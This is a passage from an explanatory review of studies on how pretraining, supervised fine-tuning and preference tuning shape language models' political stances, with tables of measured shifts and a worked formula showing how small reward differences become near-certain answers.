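These studies avoid the problems with option letters, but a base model's incoherent text can still make its lean look weaker. A revised version of *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* gives some idea of the underlying lean. The researchers took 239 policy statements from websites that match European voters with parties. They wrote each statement in six ways, including a negated version and one with the opposite meaning, and paired each version with 12 instructions. They sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement, and scored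 how consistently the model supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter immigration rules.

The base version of Olmo 3 7B and its tuned versions leaned the same way on these eight policies. The base model's positions were weaker, and on two of the policies its answers did not differ significantly from an even split between support and opposition. For this model, tuning seems to have made existing positions more consistent rather than replaced them. The prompts asked for agreement or disagreement, so the study doesn't show how often the base or tuned versions would have taken a side in free answers.

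## Which stage of training changes the answers, and how?

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant shows that tuning changed the answers, but not which stage of tuning changed them. To separate the stages, researchers have tested models at many points during tuning and have trained models on opinions mixed in fixed proportions. In these experiments, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set most of a model's stances, often early in training, and the stances followed those in the training examples. Preference tuning usually changed less, although a tiny difference in reward can lead the model to give the same answer almost every time. Researchers have not settled why ordinary tuning so often moves models towards liberal answers.

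### Stances during supervised fine-tuning

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four base models through tuning: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. Its 550 questions cover 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and come from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92%. Because the models wrote freely instead of choosing from listed options, option letters and answer order could not affect the results.

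The researchers tuned each base model on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains practical tasks with replies written by a language model. On immigration, tuning the 3B Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. The share was already close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Tuning on Alpaca raised the share of neutral answers by only 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15.

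These results match the training data. Of the WildChat examples related to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, yet the same base model became mostly more neutral after training on WildChat and mostly more supportive after training on Alpaca. SFT was also the stage that removed most of the spread in Ziaei's test of simulated respondents.

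A model's supportive answers may reflect a tendency to agree rather than liberal views. In the United States, supporting immigration, abortion rights or climate action is the liberal position, so a model that endorses whatever it is asked about would look liberal on all three. Bhatia and colleagues connect Alpaca's supportive replies to a general tendency toward agreement in machine-written training data. Asking about a topic where support is the conservative position, such as gun ownership, would help distinguish this tendency from liberal views.

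### How much preference tuning adds

Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference tuning to the SFT models: DPO, PPO and SimPO. PPO is the most common reinforcement learning method in RLHF. SimPO works like DPO, but it doesn't compare the model with an earlier version of itself during training. The table shows how the shares of supportive and neutral answers changed after tuning on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference pairs.

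| Topic | PPO: support | PPO: neutral | DPO: support | DPO: neutral | SimPO: support | SimPO: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

The researchers describe the effect of preference optimization as minimal, which is fair for only some cells of the table. Support on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, and SimPO's effect on immigration was larger than the 0.15 from SFT on Alpaca. Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases. PPO and SimPO replaced them almost entirely with supportive answers, while DPO on immigration and climate change replaced them mostly with opposing ones.

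They attribute the small changes to how seldom the two responses in a preference pair differ in stance. Most pairs in UltraFeedback and in HH-RLHF, another common dataset, differ in length, tone or style. If both responses to a question about immigration are neutral, training the model to prefer one doesn't teach it which side to take.

To test this, the researchers made 9,453 pairs of responses, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. They trained the 3B Llama model once with the supportive responses preferred and once with the opposing ones preferred. With support preferred, DPO raised supportive answers on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. With opposition preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because the SFT model seldom opposed immigration. PPO barely changed the answers in either direction, which the researchers attribute to its penalty for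 departing from the SFT model.

The DPO result supports their explanation, but the PPO results are harder to explain. PPO raised support on immigration by 0.11 with ordinary pairs, which hardly differ in stance, but did not change it (0.00) with pairs that differ mainly in stance. Something other than stance must have caused the 0.11 increase. One possibility is that the preferred responses in UltraFeedback are fuller and more direct, and that a model learning to write that way also stays neutral less often.

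### Training on a lopsided mixture of opinions

Ordinary tuning data contains many things besides opinions, but Liu and colleagues trained three base models only on mixtures of two groups' survey answers. They compared five training paths, all beginning with SFT. Some paths then added DPO, some added GRPO, and some added both in either order. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model answers a question eight times and learns from the answers that earn more reward than the others. Here, an answer earned a reward if it matched the target group's. The last stage of each path used the lopsided mixture, and any earlier stage used an even one.

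Their amplification score measures how far a model exaggerates the majority in its data. Let p be the share of training answers that come from the first group, and let the agreement score be the share of the model's answers that match that group, among those matching either group. Then

amplification = agreement − p if p is above 0.5, and p − agreement if p is below 0.5.

A model trained on 70% Democratic answers that sides with Democrats on 90% of the questions scores 0.20, or 20 points. The next table averages the scores over the three models and over party, education and religion. The highest possible average is 25 points.

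| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |

On the covered questions, the paths that end in SFT or DPO exaggerate the majority most, and the paths that end in GRPO exaggerate it least. Part of this comes from the agreement score, which counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that learned a 70/30 mixture perfectly, giving the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question, would agree with Democrats 100% of the time and score 30 points for exaggeration. When Liu and colleagues used the full answer distributions instead, the exaggeration scores fell on every path, most of all for SFT, but remained above zero. The models therefore do exaggerate the majority, but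 by less than the original scores indicate.

The column for new questions is probably the better guide to ordinary assistants, because their tuning data seldom includes the questions that pollsters ask. On new questions, the models still moved towards the majority group, but in 43 of 45 combinations of model, path and demographic trait, their average lean was smaller than the imbalance in the data. These averages might hide some exaggeration of slight majorities, because the models' preferences stopped growing once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers.

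Before any training, each base model chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, so the researchers didn't score it. This experiment therefore doesn't measure a change from the base models' own opinions.

### Can later training undo a preference?

Liu and colleagues also tried to restore an even party balance in eleven SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose preferences ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second round of SFT on a nearly even mixture of answers from both parties worked for every model. DPO on an even mixture left the models close to where they had started. To balance strongly partisan models, DPO needed a clear majority of answers from the other party.

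Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were the least reliable. When GRPO came last, no mixture could balance 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the 11 Qwen models or 8 of the 11 OLMo models. This may be because GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of eight answers to the same question. A model with a firm preference rarely gives a different answer, and when all eight answers are the same, there is almost nothing to compare.

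These results agree with the finding that SFT sets stances and preference tuning mostly keeps them. But part of SFT's larger effect could come from the size of its training steps. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO and GRPO. Developers commonly use smaller steps for preference tuning, so the comparison is realistic, but it doesn't show that DPO is inherently less able to change a preference.

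A model can also retain an earlier preference after later training changes its answers. The researchers took models that had learned Republican answers and then Democratic ones, and halved the weight changes from the last stage. On average, 59% of these models' Democratic answers switched to Republican ones, compared with 1% for models that had learned Democratic answers in both stages. Two models that give the same survey answers can therefore respond very differently to a little more training.

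### How a small difference in reward becomes near certainty

Preference tuning can also concentrate a model's answers. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use a standard formula for reinforcement learning that rewards good responses and penalises departures from the starting model. If such training ran until nothing more could be gained, the probability of a response y would be

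π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y)).

Here r(y) is the reward for the response, and π_base(y) is its probability under the model that this stage starts from, which has usually been through SFT. A larger β means a weaker penalty for departing from that model. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be divided by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula multiplies the odds of a first answer over a second by exp(β × the difference in reward). The table shows the result when the first answer has a reward 0.1 higher than the second.

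| Split before training | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 52.5/47.5 | 73/27 | 99.3/0.7 |
| 30/70 | 32/68 | 54/46 | 98.5/1.5 |

At β = 50, a difference in reward that would be trivial on any single response decides almost every answer, and it can reverse a clear majority. If the two answers earn the same reward, the starting split stays the same at any value of β. This kind of tuning therefore sharpens a model's existing lean only if the reward favours that side, either directly or through something that goes along with it, such as a confident tone.

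A slight majority among raters can have the same effect. Reward models usually learn to score responses so that the difference between two scores equals the log odds that raters prefer one response to the other. If 55% of raters prefer the liberal answer, the difference is log(55/45), or about 0.2. At β = 1, a model that started at 50/50 would reproduce the raters' 55/45 split. At β = 10, it would give the liberal answer 88% of the time. A model can therefore give near-certain answers even when the people who supplied its training data disagreed a great deal.

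The formula describes an ideal endpoint, and real training stops earlier. Dierking and colleagues still found the expected pattern when they trained Llama 3.1 towards one side of a set of value questions. On new questions, the model chose the rewarded side 52% of the time at β = 5, 69% at β = 20 and about 90% at β = 50, compared with the 50% expected if training had no effect. When they reversed the preferred answer on 45% of the training questions to imitate disagreement among raters, the model still chose the slightly favoured side 70% of the time at the highest β they tried.

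They also tested a remedy in which the developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training penalises the model for differing from that mixture. In two small trials, answers on the topic covered by the penalty moved closer to the chosen mixture, while the reward still made answers on another topic one-sided.

### Losing the ability to take the other side

A model with a one-sided default might still take the other side when asked. To test this, Dierking and colleagues used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of six value scales. On questions the model had not seen, they then measured which side it chose by default, whether it followed instructions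 to take either side, and whether it could tell which answer belonged to which side.

The results for Llama 3.1 are averages over the twelve copies. The last column shows the same copies after extra training on matching answers to sides.

| | Before | After one-sided SFT | After extra training on matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
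| Matches the answers to both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

One-sided training almost completely removed the model's ability to choose the opposite answer on request. Refusal explains little of this, because on most of the failed questions the model also couldn't identify the answer it had been asked to choose. The extra training restored the model's ability to identify and choose the opposite answer but left its default answers mostly unchanged, so a model can favor one side by default and still be able to take the other.

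The loss was much smaller when the models wrote their answers. Dierking and colleagues had another model rate how well the text took the requested side, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. When they asked for the side opposed to the training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still on the requested side. So a model could argue for a position in its own words even if it failed to pick that position from a list.

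The training in this experiment was deliberately extreme. GPT-4.1 mini was already an assistant when the researchers began, and it followed instructions to take either side well, so ordinary tuning had not removed that ability. The tuned models that Grief-Albert and colleagues polled also changed their answers when asked to imitate different groups, and they changed them too much. The danger seems to come from strong training on a single perspective, which could happen if a developer tuned a model to hold one set of values on contested questions.

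### A "base" model that chose the liberal answer 82% of the time

In a smaller test, Dierking and colleagues used Pew questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans have opposite majorities. Before they trained it, their "base" model gave the liberal group's answer on 82% of the political questions held back for testing. If this model had been pretrained but not tuned, the result would be striking evidence that the liberal lean comes before tuning.

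The model behind the 82% figure was probably already tuned. Dierking and colleagues don't name it, and they use "base" for whatever model their own training starts from, including GPT-4.1 mini, which is a finished assistant, and a version of Llama 3 that had been through SFT. The figure therefore fits the many other results showing that tuned models are left of centre, and it should not count as evidence about pretraining.

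Training this model towards one group made it give that group's answers 93% of the time, averaged over the liberal and conservative versions. The share of questions on which it could take either side on request fell from 46% to 31%. This loss was much smaller than on the everyday decisions, partly because the model was already bad at the task.

### Where does the liberal lean come from?

One explanation is that models learn the opinions of the people who rate their responses. Santurkar and colleagues noted that OpenAI's tuned models best matched groups that resembled the contractors OpenAI had described, many of whom were young and college-educated. But the shift in country scores that Ryan and colleagues found also appeared in models whose preference data came from GPT-4. Preferred and rejected responses also differ little in stance, so raters have few chances to pass on their politics.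 Contractors may have had more influence through the example replies they wrote for SFT than through their ratings.

Reward models could themselves favor some opinions over others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gave seven open reward models 493 of the Pew questions, recorded the reward for each option, and converted the rewards into an answer distribution. The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes under $30,000 well, but matched people with extreme ideologies badly. The order of demographic groups from best to worst matched was similar across the seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67.

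This is nearly the opposite of the lean towards liberal, educated and wealthy people that the reward models would have to account for. It also closely resembles the pattern that evenly spread answers produce in base models, and Elle's method could produce the same effect. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, the conversion spreads its answers almost evenly, even if one option is slightly ahead on every question. According to the formula, a language model trained with a large β would turn those slight advantages into near certainty. The groups closest to the reward models are therefore weak evidence of which opinions the reward models would teach.

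Even a clear preference in a reward model may not carry over to the language model trained with it. Starling, for example, did not adopt its reward model's country rankings. Reward models could still be a cause, but the evidence is weak.

The lean could also come from pretraining and become visible only when tuning makes the answers coherent. The base version of Olmo 3 7B fits this account because it leaned the same way as its tuned versions on eight policies, but less firmly. The slight excess of left-leaning documents in Olmo 2's pretraining data also fits.

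Liu and colleagues provide another test, although they didn't design it as one. They used SFT to train some of their models on an even mixture of Democratic and Republican answers, which taught the models to answer survey questions without favouring a party. If pretraining had left a strong liberal lean, it should have appeared on the questions that SFT didn't cover. The table shows the share of answers to those questions that matched Democrats rather than Republicans.

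| Base model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.41 | 0.64 |

The direct answers show no liberal lean. All three models lean slightly towards Democrats when they reason before answering, though with 100 questions per model, a score within about 0.1 of an even split could be due to chance. The even mixture may have taught the models to be balanced, so the test can't rule out a weak lean from pretraining. But it is evidence against a strong lean that appears as soon as a model learns to answer.

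A lean from pretraining also can't fully determine a model's answers, because further training can move them to either side. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado trained one version of GPT-3.5 on text from left-leaning magazines and authors, and another on text from right-leaning ones such as *National Review*. On political orientation tests, the first version scored left and the second scored right. GPT-3.5 had already been tuned and leaned left, so the second version shows that a modest amount of text can reverse a lean. However, Rozado chose the text for its politics, so the experiment doesn't show how ordinary tuning data affects a model's answers.

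The best-supported explanation for the change in newer open models' answers is that these models learn from replies written by other tuned models. SFT most clearly sets stances, and much SFT data is now machine-written. WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5, and models trained on them became more neutral. Alpaca's replies came from text-davinci-003, which had the clearest liberal lean in the Pew comparison.

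Replies may pass on political opinions even when they don't mention politics. Liu and colleagues had partisan versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the teachers, answer 5,000 questions from tests of general knowledge, common sense or mathematics, then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models, the students, on the answers. In every combination of student model and test subject, students of a Democratic-leaning teacher gave more Democratic answers to survey questions than students of a Republican-leaning one. The same was true for education and religion. These teachers had learned little besides survey opinions, so the effect of an ordinary assistant's replies could be much weaker.

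Copying can explain how a lean spreads from one model to the next, but not how the first tuned models acquired it. OpenAI trained its early assistants largely on demonstrations and ratings from human contractors, and outsiders can't inspect that data. The contractors' opinions, the company's instructions to them and the pretraining text all remain possible causes.
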